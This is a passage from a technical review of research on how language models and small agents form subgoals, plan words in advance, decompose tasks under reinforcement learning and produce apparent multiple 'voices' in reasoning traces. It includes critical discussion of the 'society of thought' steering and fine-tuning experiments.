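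$$r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_z \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\epsilon$$

where r is the reward, T the number of steps and ε the random part of the code. The sum on the left collects noise from every action, so its variance grows with the length of the episode. The signal on the right has no such sum. It does get noisier as codes get longer, which is a reason to keep them to eight numbers.

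### How much the network did by itself

Every recording came from an agent that pursued one of a few subgoals at a time. The network learned this division without labels because it helped to predict the next action. But the division was already present in the process that made the data, so it wasn't a new way to divide a task. Human writing also comes from people with goals, which is some reason to expect something similar in language models. However, people have far more than four goals and often pursue several at once. The networks were also tiny. The grid transformer had roughly three million weights, about a thousandth as many as a small language model, and Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because their setting was so controlled.

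The failure of token-level training also limits what we can conclude about emergence from this result. The pretrained transformer's activations contained information about subgoals, but the actions sampled from it reproduced sequences in its training data and did not try the subgoals in new orders. To get new combinations, the researchers had to add a module, which they designed to hold one code at a time, keep it for a while and then replace it. They built in the form of a plan, and training determined its content. By Sutton's standard in *The Bitter Lesson*, that is still some built-in structure, though much less than a list of subgoals or a planner prompt.

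Alternatively, the controllers may implant a subgoal instead of using the one the network already has. Their design is similar to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, and fine-tuning can create behaviour that the network never had. The success on new orders and the failure of joint training make this less likely but don't rule it out.

A cleaner test, activation patching, uses an activation that the network produced itself. A researcher records the residual stream in one run, inserts it into another run with a different goal, and checks whether the behaviour now fits the first run's goal. Most evidence from this method comes from language models.

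### Two steps within a single token

A language model can also divide a task across its layers before it writes anything. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025), using 15 two-step tasks and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model must find a word's antonym and then capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". Each prompt contains five examples that show only inputs and final answers, without intermediate words such as "slow".

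In the first experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards. If they blocked it early enough, the model learned nothing from the examples. If they blocked it somewhat later, the model often gave an intermediate answer such as "slow", and if they blocked it later still, it gave the correct answer, "Slow". The model had evidently learned one half of the task from the examples several layers before the other. If it had learned the task as a single unit, the correct answer would have appeared without the intermediate stage.

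Cross-task patching tests whether the state that the examples produce can be reused. Yang and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over 100 two-step prompts, then inserted the average into prompts for just one of the steps, with no examples. They measured how much of the benefit of having examples this restored:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with patch} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

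The strength averaged 0.66 over six representative tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.92 for finding the antonym but only 0.24 for capitalising. One likely reason for the low score is that the inserted state made the model do both steps, turning "fast" into "Slow" when the correct answer was "Fast". The patch shows that the state affects behaviour, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two steps.

The researchers also used LogitLens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer to see which words the model would predict from that layer. When the task was to name a country's capital in lower case, the ordinary form of the name was most prominent in the middle layers, and the lower-case form overtook it later. This evidence is observational, like a probe's. The results were less clear in a test on 69 realistic prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, formatting instructions took effect abruptly,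 between layers 17 and 20, while instructions about tone and about what to include took effect gradually.

These models found the intermediate step without any example of it, but people had chosen tasks with two distinct steps, and the subgoal lasted for only a few layers at one token. The ant's subgoal had to guide behaviour over a long series of actions, which is closer to what a sub-agent would need.

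### Planning a word in advance

For a language model, the nearest equivalent is planning a word before writing it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's internal states share with later text, and finds that they retain information about more distant tokens when the task demands it. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that such information isn't enough to establish planning, because a probe could predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model does no planning. To count something as planning, they require the model to have a representation of the future word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the preceding words so that it fits.

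Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They broke the activations of Qwen-3 models into interpretable features and found some that stood for "accountant" before the article appeared. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made it much better, while boosting random features did not help. The effect on "a", the more common article, was close to zero. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" unaided, but the intervention also worked on the 4- and 8-billion versions, which suggests that they have a weaker form of the same mechanism.

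Rhyming couplets require a longer plan, and they are the clearest case of a network holding information that it does not use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme at the end of the second line from the line break before it. The probes did well in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then patched the line break, replacing its residual stream with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, up to 63% of the completions took the new rhyme, though the 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The same patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in both, so they were still relying on the original rhyme word. The line break may have picked up the rhyme by attending to that word, without any later computation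 using it there.

Ma and Rui also found that five attention heads in Gemma carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the full effect.

Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen models, which are smaller, mostly seem to look the rhyme up when they need it. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end of the line direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model retrieves the rhyme's sound. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger Qwen models adopt the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't suit it any better than the old ones, so by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the models planned forwards but not backwards.

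Ordinary pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan more. After each prediction, the model continues from the real text, so if it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still continues from the correct "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output puts more pressure on it to plan, because the model must then continue from its own earlier choices. The model can also make planning easier by writing a subgoal into the token stream, where attention can look it up in the same way as a rhyme.

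## How written reasoning comes to break a task into subgoals

A model has to write a subgoal before it can look back at it, and most published text gives it little practice in writing them. A textbook usually prints a proof without the failed attempts that came before it.

### Search written out as text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when it is also trained on failed attempts. They wrote 12 conventional search procedures for Countdown, recorded 500,000 searches as text with the dead ends included, and trained a small transformer from scratch on the records. Only 57% of these searches reached their target. They trained a second transformer on 500,000 correct solutions without dead ends. The first model solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the second solved 25.73%, even though the second had trained on far more correct solutions.

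The researchers then had the first model generate new searches and trained it on 100,000 that reached the target. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a reinforcement learning method that also favoured short searches added about 6. After this training on outcomes, the models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 procedures they first learned from could solve.

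The moves in these searches did not include setting a subgoal, which the researchers left for future work. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) added subgoals from outside. Its method replaces a step in the model's search with a subgoal, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there.

The Stream of Search paper prints a search for a way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The search computes 74 − 44 = 30 straight away and 36 − 24 = 12 soon after, which leaves only 30 − 12 = 18. It tries 24 other combinations before that subtraction, because it works through the options level by level and nothing in the text marks 30 and 12 as useful.

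### The same puzzle with subgoals

A model that wrote down what it was aiming for could solve the puzzle like this:

| Line | Text | Function | Earlier lines it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. | States the goal | None |
| 2 | 18 = 30 − 12, so make 30 from two of the numbers and 12 from the other two. | Sets two subgoals | 1 |
| 3 | For the 30: 74 − 36 = 38, too big. | Tries and rejects a step | 1, 2 |
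| 4 | 74 − 44 = 30. | Reaches the first subgoal | 1, 2 |
| 5 | That leaves 24 and 36, and 36 − 24 = 12. | Reaches the second subgoal | 1, 2, 4 |
| 6 | Back to the 18: 30 − 12 = 18. | Returns to the main line | 2, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Each number appears once. | Checks the answer | 1, 4, 5 |

No later line depends on line 3. Line 5 depends on line 4 only for which numbers are left. If line 2 had reserved 74 and 44 to make the 30, two workers could have done lines 4 and 5 at the same time.

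Line 2 is also hard to label, because it both works backwards from the target and sets out intermediate results to aim for. The classifier prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) allows only one label per step, so line 2 must be labelled either backward chaining or subgoal setting. Other classifiers check for each behaviour separately and could count it as both. Subgoal counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

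### Four behaviours and two models

In their 2025 paper on cognitive behaviours, Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown to compare two pretrained models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with the same reinforcement learning, giving a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for format. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

The researchers examined four behaviours as a possible cause: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), subgoal setting and backward chaining. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, they fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed chosen behaviours. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

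In one control, priming with traces that showed the behaviours but always ended in a wrong answer worked just as well. In another, priming with traces of the same length, filled with placeholder tokens, left Llama at roughly 30–35%. So Llama had not been held back by a lack of correct examples or of room to write. Llama also matched Qwen without any Countdown examples after continued pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of web mathematics, selected and rewritten to be rich in the four behaviours. Similar text with few of these behaviours helped little.

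The result is less encouraging for subgoals. When the priming traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of these last two persisted when the traces combined it only with backtracking.

A likely reason is that these puzzles are small enough to solve by trial and error. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 1,152 search paths for a puzzle with four numbers. By the same method, a puzzle with three numbers has only 48, and half of the training puzzles had three. Some subgoals may also have gone unwritten. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and moved on to the next attempt. It was still rejecting wrong results, but a classifier would have found less verification in the text.

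### Planning phrases

Competition mathematics is harder to solve by trial and error. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the tokens of a mathematical trace into planning tokens, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and execution tokens, which are all the rest, including calculations. To find the planning phrases, they collected sequences of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

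They tracked planning and execution tokens through reinforcement learning in eight models. Early on, the models quickly became more certain of their execution tokens. Then their planning phrases became more varied, and their traces became longer and more accurate. The first phase was short or absent in stronger models. GPT-4o sorted the failed attempts by cause, and planning errors fell more than other errors.

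These trends do not show that the planning phrases caused the improvement, and the method of finding them is crude. A stock opening that appears in most solutions could pass the frequency test without planning anything. (Some of the phrases also read like a second speaker interrupting, which raises the separate matter of voices.)

The researchers' intervention is stronger evidence. Instead of giving every token in an attempt the same score A, their method, HICRA, changes the score for planning tokens:

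$$A' = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

Wang and colleagues score each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a success scores 0.75 and a failure scores −0.25. HICRA changes these scores to 0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens, which reinforces those tokens more when an attempt succeeds and penalizes them less when it fails. With Qwen3-4B-Base, HICRA raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.9% under ordinary training to 31.0%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the same test fell from 8.9% to 8.3%, and results on other tests were mixed.

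Wang and colleagues argue that models inherit the hierarchy from the human solutions in their pretraining data and rediscover it during reinforcement learning. Their title includes the word "emergent", but they don't think that training with reward creates the hierarchy. HICRA is also partly designed by hand, since people decided which tokens deserved extra credit.

### Which sentences steer a trace

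A sentence can sound like a plan and have no effect on what comes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of individual sentences in 20 reasoning traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and came from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

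For each sentence S, the researchers had the model continue the trace 100 times with S in place and 100 times from the point just before it. In the second set, the model wrote some other sentence T, and they kept only the cases where T differed in meaning from S. They then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A \mid S)\,\big]$$

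Here A and A′ are the answers with and without the sentence S, and the divergence is zero if S makes no difference to them. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, scored higher than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts.

An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranks calculations as most important instead. Both results make sense. In the marked-up puzzle, a forced answer would probably improve only after the calculations in line 4 or 5, but line 2 had already made those calculations likely.

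One of the traces has much the same structure as that puzzle. The problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of ending with the right answer rises sharply. It calculates the decimal value, 419,430, and from that gets 19 bits. Then it notices the conflict with 20, rechecks the conversion, and returns to explain why the two answers differ.

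The researchers also blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. Blocking the sentence that noted the conflict markedly changed the predictions in the sentence that returned to it, 22 sentences later. Blocking the sentence that gave 419,430 changed the predictions in the recheck. This is good evidence that the model was using its earlier results when it returned to the main line of reasoning.

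The third method measures attention. Certain attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which tend to be plans, doubts and checks. The three methods agree only loosely, as the resampling scores correlate at about 0.2 with the scores from each of the other two. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that a sentence's position in the trace confounds the attention results.

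*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts a reasoning trace short at successive points and checks how much the model's predicted answer changes. It concludes that rewarding only the answer isn't enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

### Independent branches in serial text

Subgoals that do not need each other's results could go to separate workers. In *Multiverse*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) looked for such subgoals in reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. More than 98% of the traces contained branches that could have run in parallel, with about seven sets of these branches per trace. About 79% of the sets were "collective", meaning that every branch contributes to the result, as the 30 and the 12 both do. Most of the others explored alternatives, only some of which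 ended up in the solution. In R1's traces, the most frequent kind was a set of separate subtasks (3.4 per trace), followed by a division into cases (2.0).

The models were much worse at making this structure explicit. When Yang and colleagues described the permitted parallel structures in a prompt and asked R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to use them, the models marked about 90% fewer branches than were implicit in the text. The researchers also trained a classifier on the final-layer activations of three open models to detect when a set of parallel branches was about to begin, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that the models reproduce these structures from patterns in their pretraining data without recognising them.

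That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model may be able to handle a structure but fail to use an unfamiliar notation for it, and the classifier used only the last layer, which mainly serves to produce the next token. The count of branches also shows only that the text divides into independent parts. In a single stream, the second branch can still attend to the first, so the model may have used the first to write the second. Yang and colleagues went on to train a model to run such branches in parallel.

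### Does reward create decomposition or select it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new ways of reasoning or brings out ones it already has. The priming experiments support the second view, because Llama improved little until it was primed with the reasoning behaviours. More recently, researchers have tried to separate which ways of reasoning a model is capable of from when it uses them.

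Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids of a pretrained (base) model and a version of it trained to reason. They used the trained model's activations to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning behaviour. For each category, they found a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the base model's residual stream. The base model then generated the solutions. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

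The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model scored 61.1%, its hybrid 81.8% and the version trained by reinforcement learning 95.8%, so the hybrid closed about 60% of the gap. Averaged over four such pairs and three tests, the figure was 76%, with only about 5–12% of tokens steered. For models that had learned by imitating another model's traces, it was 11%. Choosing the categories at random cut recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs the researchers tested, so the hybrid needed the right behaviour, not just any steering. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, whereas imitation can teach it new ones.

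However, the hybrid relies on the trained model throughout, and its vectors were optimised to reproduce that model's next tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for imitation may be partly due to the limits of their vectors.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a simpler intervention without vectors. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions, but substituted the first-choice token of its reinforcement-trained version wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.00%, the trained model 19.32% and the combination 18.44%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement training.

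Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no information about the problem, so the base model must already have had a better way of working that it seldom used. The later substitutions contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect.

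Favouring the base model's most probable solutions is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method called power sampling and got no consistent gain on AIME. If reinforcement learning works by selection, it must teach the model which choice suits the problem, not just amplify the choices that were already most probable.

The controlled experiments in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) clearly show this matching of method to problem. The researchers invented an arithmetic task with renamed numbers so that a small Qwen model could not simply rely on familiar sums. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. The researchers taught one copy of the model to reason forwards, another to reason backwards, and a third to use either method at random. All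 three scored about 80% on short problems.

They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only the answer. The copy taught both methods learned which to use for each type of problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%. Neither learned the method it had not been taught, although using it would have earned more reward.

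*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by improving a model at subtasks it can already solve, until it can combine them into chains that the base model never produced. This effect could be large. If a solution takes ten independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

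Whether a model learns to combine steps seems to depend on whether its training problems require it. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.39%, compared with 40.27% after reinforcement learning on separate problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on isolated mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but did not reliably improve performance on problems combining them. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy.

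The two camps disagree partly because they count different things as decomposition. Models learn to write steps like "first make 30" in pretraining, and none of these experiments found that reward produced a kind of decomposition the model had not already met. But decomposing a task also includes knowing that a particular puzzle calls for a 30 and a 12, and when to give up on them, and reward contributes substantially to that. People still contributed a good deal in *Composition-RL*, because they had chained the problems together and so set the boundary between the subtasks before the model started.

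## How distinct voices and roles appear in a reasoning trace

Some planning phrases in reasoning traces, such as "let's try a different approach", read as if a second person had joined in. Kim and colleagues argue that reasoning models do produce an exchange among several perspectives, written by one model in one stream, and that this "society of thought" is part of the reason they do well. They also argue that training with an outcome reward leads models to do this without being asked.

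In 2023, Wang, Mao and colleagues introduced Solo Performance Prompting, which prompts one model to play several personas who work on a task together. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) cites it along with Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, which describes intelligence as the product of many interacting agents. With a persona prompt, a person still decides that there will be several voices, as in a hand-built team with Planner and Critic prompts, but the voices all share one context. Kim and colleagues use several experiments to argue that voices also appear unprompted, and these experiments differ a good deal in how much they can prove.

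### Counting conversational behaviours

The first experiment compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, ordinary chat models built from the same pretrained networks. The models attempted 8,262 problems from six benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. The chat models do not normally write out their reasoning, so they were prompted to. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in every trace.

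Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer text contains more of nearly everything. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the equation

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_m + \gamma \log(\text{length}_{ij}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here Y is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. μ accounts for effects specific to the problem, including its difficulty, and β is the remaining difference for model m, which the table gives in percentage points.

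| Behaviour | What counts | DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B over Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Why...? Because..." | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | 1.2 (not significant) | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if..." | 19.1 | 34.4 |

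Most of these differences are large, but conflict in R1 is an exception. R1's traces contain about twice as many conflicts as V3's (3.19 against 1.50 on average), but the difference nearly disappears once length is taken into account. This is awkward for the theory because conflict is the behaviour most like a debate, and R1 is the better known of the two reasoning models. The paper reports R1's other three results in the main text and this one only in a supplementary table.

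The judge also applied a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales devised in 1950 for observing small groups of people. It has twelve roles, such as asking for information, agreeing and showing tension. R1 asked for information 2.67 times per trace and V3 0.01 times. R1 agreed with something 3.59 times and V3 0.18 times. But two of the roles, raising another person's status and deflating it, averaged 0.00 in R1. These are the roles that make the least sense without a second person. Somebody working alone can ask a question, answer it and agree with the answer, so the pattern fits a person thinking aloud at least as well as it fits a group. (A group of polite experts might not score much on those two roles either.)

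Kim and colleagues point out that the conversational behaviours are more frequent on harder problems, as one would expect if they were useful. Traces averaged about seven perspective shifts on graduate-level science questions and about 1.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. But the relationship is loose. The category that the judge rated easiest, a type of logical deduction, averaged 3.1 conflicts per trace, while a set of questions about logical fallacies, which it rated much harder, averaged 2.1. These averages are also raw counts, and models tend to write more on hard problems, so longer traces may explain part of the increase.

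### Which behaviours go with correct answers

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage passes through the conversational behaviours. The advantage is about 26 percentage points, and by their calculation the behaviours and Bales's roles account for more than 20% of it. Each route through a behaviour is a product of two numbers: how much more of the behaviour the reasoning models show, and how much accuracy changes with each extra instance. For the positive roles, which are mostly agreement, this gives

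$$4.017 \times 0.020 \approx 0.080$$

or 8 percentage points. The same calculation gives 3.6 points for question and answer, but −2.0 for perspective shifts and −1.7 for conflict. So the two behaviours that would best justify calling the trace a debate go with slightly *lower* accuracy, and agreement alone contributes more than the total of about 7 points for all the behaviours and roles together.

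This is hard to reconcile with the idea that diverse perspectives improve the answer by clashing. It may also be weak evidence that agreement helps, because finding the correct answer could produce the agreement. A model that has just found an expression equal to the target tends to write something like "Yes, that's it" or "Perfect", which the judge would presumably count as a positive role. An analysis of this kind can't determine whether agreement led to the correct answer or the reverse, whatever it controls for, because it only looks at traces that the models had already written.

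### Dividing a trace among speakers

In the next experiment, the judge counted the perspectives in each trace, assigned every stretch of text to one of them, filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each perspective and described its expertise. It found five perspectives in R1's trace on a chemistry problem, including an "Associative Expert" that recalls similar reactions and a "Critical Verifier" that rechecks assumptions and calculations. It found seven when R1 had to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that kept objecting to changes in meaning. It found only one in V3's attempt at each task. The LessWrong commentary *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates from the paper's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4.

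Kim and colleagues checked the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates. Its estimate of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82% of the tokens to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. These accuracies are well above chance, so the judge can evidently tell voices apart when a text contains more than one.

But every one of these debates had at least two speakers, so the check can't measure how often the judge would split a single author's text into several voices, which is the error that matters here. The judge's instructions make that error likely. They list signs of a new perspective, including the words "but", "wait", "however" and "let me check", a change from calculating to verifying, and a move from one subproblem to another. They also tell the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between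 perspectives. Under these rules, the judge could count one person who sets up a sum, works it out and then checks it as three people.

The judge doesn't always do this, since it found only one perspective in V3's traces. But those traces contain few of the listed signs, so they don't test whether the judge can recognise a monologue that has them. A better control would be a recording of one mathematician thinking aloud, including false starts. It would also help to know whether two judges divide a trace into speakers in the same way. The researchers report good agreement between Gemini, a second model and a human rater on the counts of behaviours, but their evidence for the division into speakers comes from the debates.

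The personality scores have a similar weakness. The perspectives in reasoning models' traces varied more than those in chat models' traces, most of all in agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Kim and colleagues link the spread in neuroticism to research suggesting that variety in this trait helps human teams. However, the questionnaire asks whether someone "tends to find fault with others" and "gets nervous easily". A passage that checks earlier work finds fault by definition, and one that says "hmm, maybe" will look nervous. The scores may therefore be just another way of recording that some passages check and others hesitate. The LessWrong commentary, though largely favorable, also notes that the personality scoring was validated less than the other measures.

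### Turning up a word of surprise

The evidence so far doesn't show that the voices help, so Kim and colleagues tested this by changing a model's activations while it reasoned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features that are each rarely active. It had 32,768 features and took its input from layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model "distilled" from R1, meaning that it learned to reason by imitating R1's traces. They chose feature 30939, which is active on words such as "Oh!". A language model summarised the feature as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement, and about 66% of the passages that activate it are conversational.

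At every token, the researchers added the feature's vector d to the residual stream h with strength s:

$$h' = h + s \cdot d$$

On 1,024 Countdown puzzles, accuracy was 27.1% with no steering, 54.8% at a strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Steering at +15 and −15 was excessive and lowered accuracy. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours and the four behaviours that earlier work on Countdown had linked to success, including verification and backtracking.

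The doubling is striking and often quoted, but the steered feature marks surprise, not a persona. The printed examples suggest a plainer explanation. One puzzle asks for 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, the model barely searched. It wrote a short paragraph, used 2.5, 1.5 and 3, which were not among the given numbers, and got the answer wrong. With steering, it began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations and eventually reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. The vector may have pushed the model into the long exploratory style it had learned from R1, in which case the searching improved the answers and the exclamations were just part of the style. Similarly, when researchers made a Qwen base model begin its answers with "Alright", it recovered a good part of the gain from reinforcement learning, though that word hardly introduces multiple voices.

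The researchers adjusted for trace length when they measured the behaviours, but they adjusted only for the problem when they compared accuracy. A fairer test would give the unsteered model as many tokens as the steered one, for instance by letting it make several attempts.

They did test whether steering any feature would have the same effect. They took 300 random features that are active in conversation more often than average and 300 that are active in it less often, and had the model solve 16 puzzles while steering each one. The conversational features did better by 4.17 percentage points. The difference is some evidence that conversation matters in general, but it is small compared with the 27.7 points for feature 30939, which the researchers had selected by hand. The conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, and the others did not. The start of a sentence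 is where a model chooses what to do next, so position might explain some of the 4 points.

A last analysis tested whether the steered model's internal activations also showed the diversity that the judge had found in the text. A language model used the descriptions of the 32,768 features to sort them into personality-related, expertise-related and other. After positive steering, traces activated about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features, adjusted for length.

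The feature descriptions are too unreliable to support much. The paper lists feature 26139 as a personality feature for "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" and also, with identical activation figures, as an expertise feature for integers and their properties. Feature 14476 is described as emotional themes in narratives in one list and as quantities and their units in the other. Since the model was solving arithmetic puzzles, the mathematical descriptions are much more likely to be right. If so, at least some of the increase in "personality" reflects more arithmetic.

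### Rewarding only correct answers

The experiment most relevant to emergence applied reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning. The reward was 0.9 for a correct Countdown answer plus 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for dialogue. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Question-and-answer sequences became frequent first, followed by perspective shifts and conflicts. Perspective shifts peaked around step 160 and then declined, as the model needed to change approach less often. Reconciliation barely rose, which Kim and colleagues take to mean that the approaches competed instead of cooperating.

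The measured increase in conversation depends on what the judge counted, as an annotated trace from step 120 shows. The puzzle asks for 14 from 3, 56, 66 and 44. The first passage has four attempted sums, each ending in a remark such as "This does not equal 14." The judge recorded four questions with answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications, so every failed sum was counted under all four headings. The judge's instructions even give "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" as an example of a question and its answer. On this task, more conversation largely means more trying and checking of sums, and we would expect rewarding correct answers to increase that. The same double counting could explain why the paper finds that verification and question-and-answer sequences rise together. It is also less interesting that reconciliation stayed flat, because a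 sum either equals the target or doesn't, which leaves nothing to reconcile.

Kim and colleagues describe this trace as the work of two personas, one that tries combinations and one that reflects on whether the puzzle can be solved. They take the switch to "we" as a sign that the personas recognise they are a group. But phrases like "we need to find a combination" are common in textbooks and in the writing of mathematicians, including those who work alone. The step-40 trace they compare it with uses "I" and lists expressions without working most of them out.

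The trace shows a modest division of labour, with some sentences doing arithmetic and others commenting on progress. The second voice was not much use here. It contributes "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem", then "We are still not finding a solution", and finally concludes that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 solves it. A more effective critic might have noticed that the attempts used almost nothing but addition and subtraction.

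As with subgoals, the experiment can't show that reward created these voices, because the base model could presumably already produce exchanges like these.

### Dialogue compared with monologue

The last experiment is the best designed. Kim and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write solutions to the same problems in two styles. In the dialogues, two to four characters with stated personalities reach a group answer, while in the monologues one voice reasons step by step. Both sets contain only correct solutions. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a small model on 500 examples of one style or the other, then trained every copy on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning.

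| Model and training step | After dialogue | After monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The LessWrong commentary puts a Qwen model with no fine-tuning at 6% at step 40. It calls this comparison perhaps the strongest piece of evidence in the paper, which makes sense because the problems and answers are the same and only the style differs.

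However, the dialogue and monologue also differ in content, as the first printed pair of examples shows. The problem gives the greatest common divisor and least common multiple of two numbers and asks for their smallest possible sum. In the dialogue, one character wrongly rejects the pair 2 and 7, the other objects, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue contains no mistakes, so only the dialogue gives a model that imitates it practice in noticing an error and going back. In the other two printed dialogues, the characters take turns and agree. The work on priming had already shown that Llama-3.2-3B improves greatly on Countdown after imitating traces with backtracking and verification, and those traces did not need characters. Until someone compares the dialogue with a monologue that has as many corrections, the result supports the value of practice in self-correction more clearly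 than the value of speakers.

The Llama version also suggests that separate, labelled speakers weren't essential to the advantage of dialogue. In the Qwen dialogues, each turn had its own marked block. For Llama, the researchers joined the characters' turns into a single block of reasoning to keep the texts at comparable lengths, yet the advantage of dialogue was larger than in Qwen.

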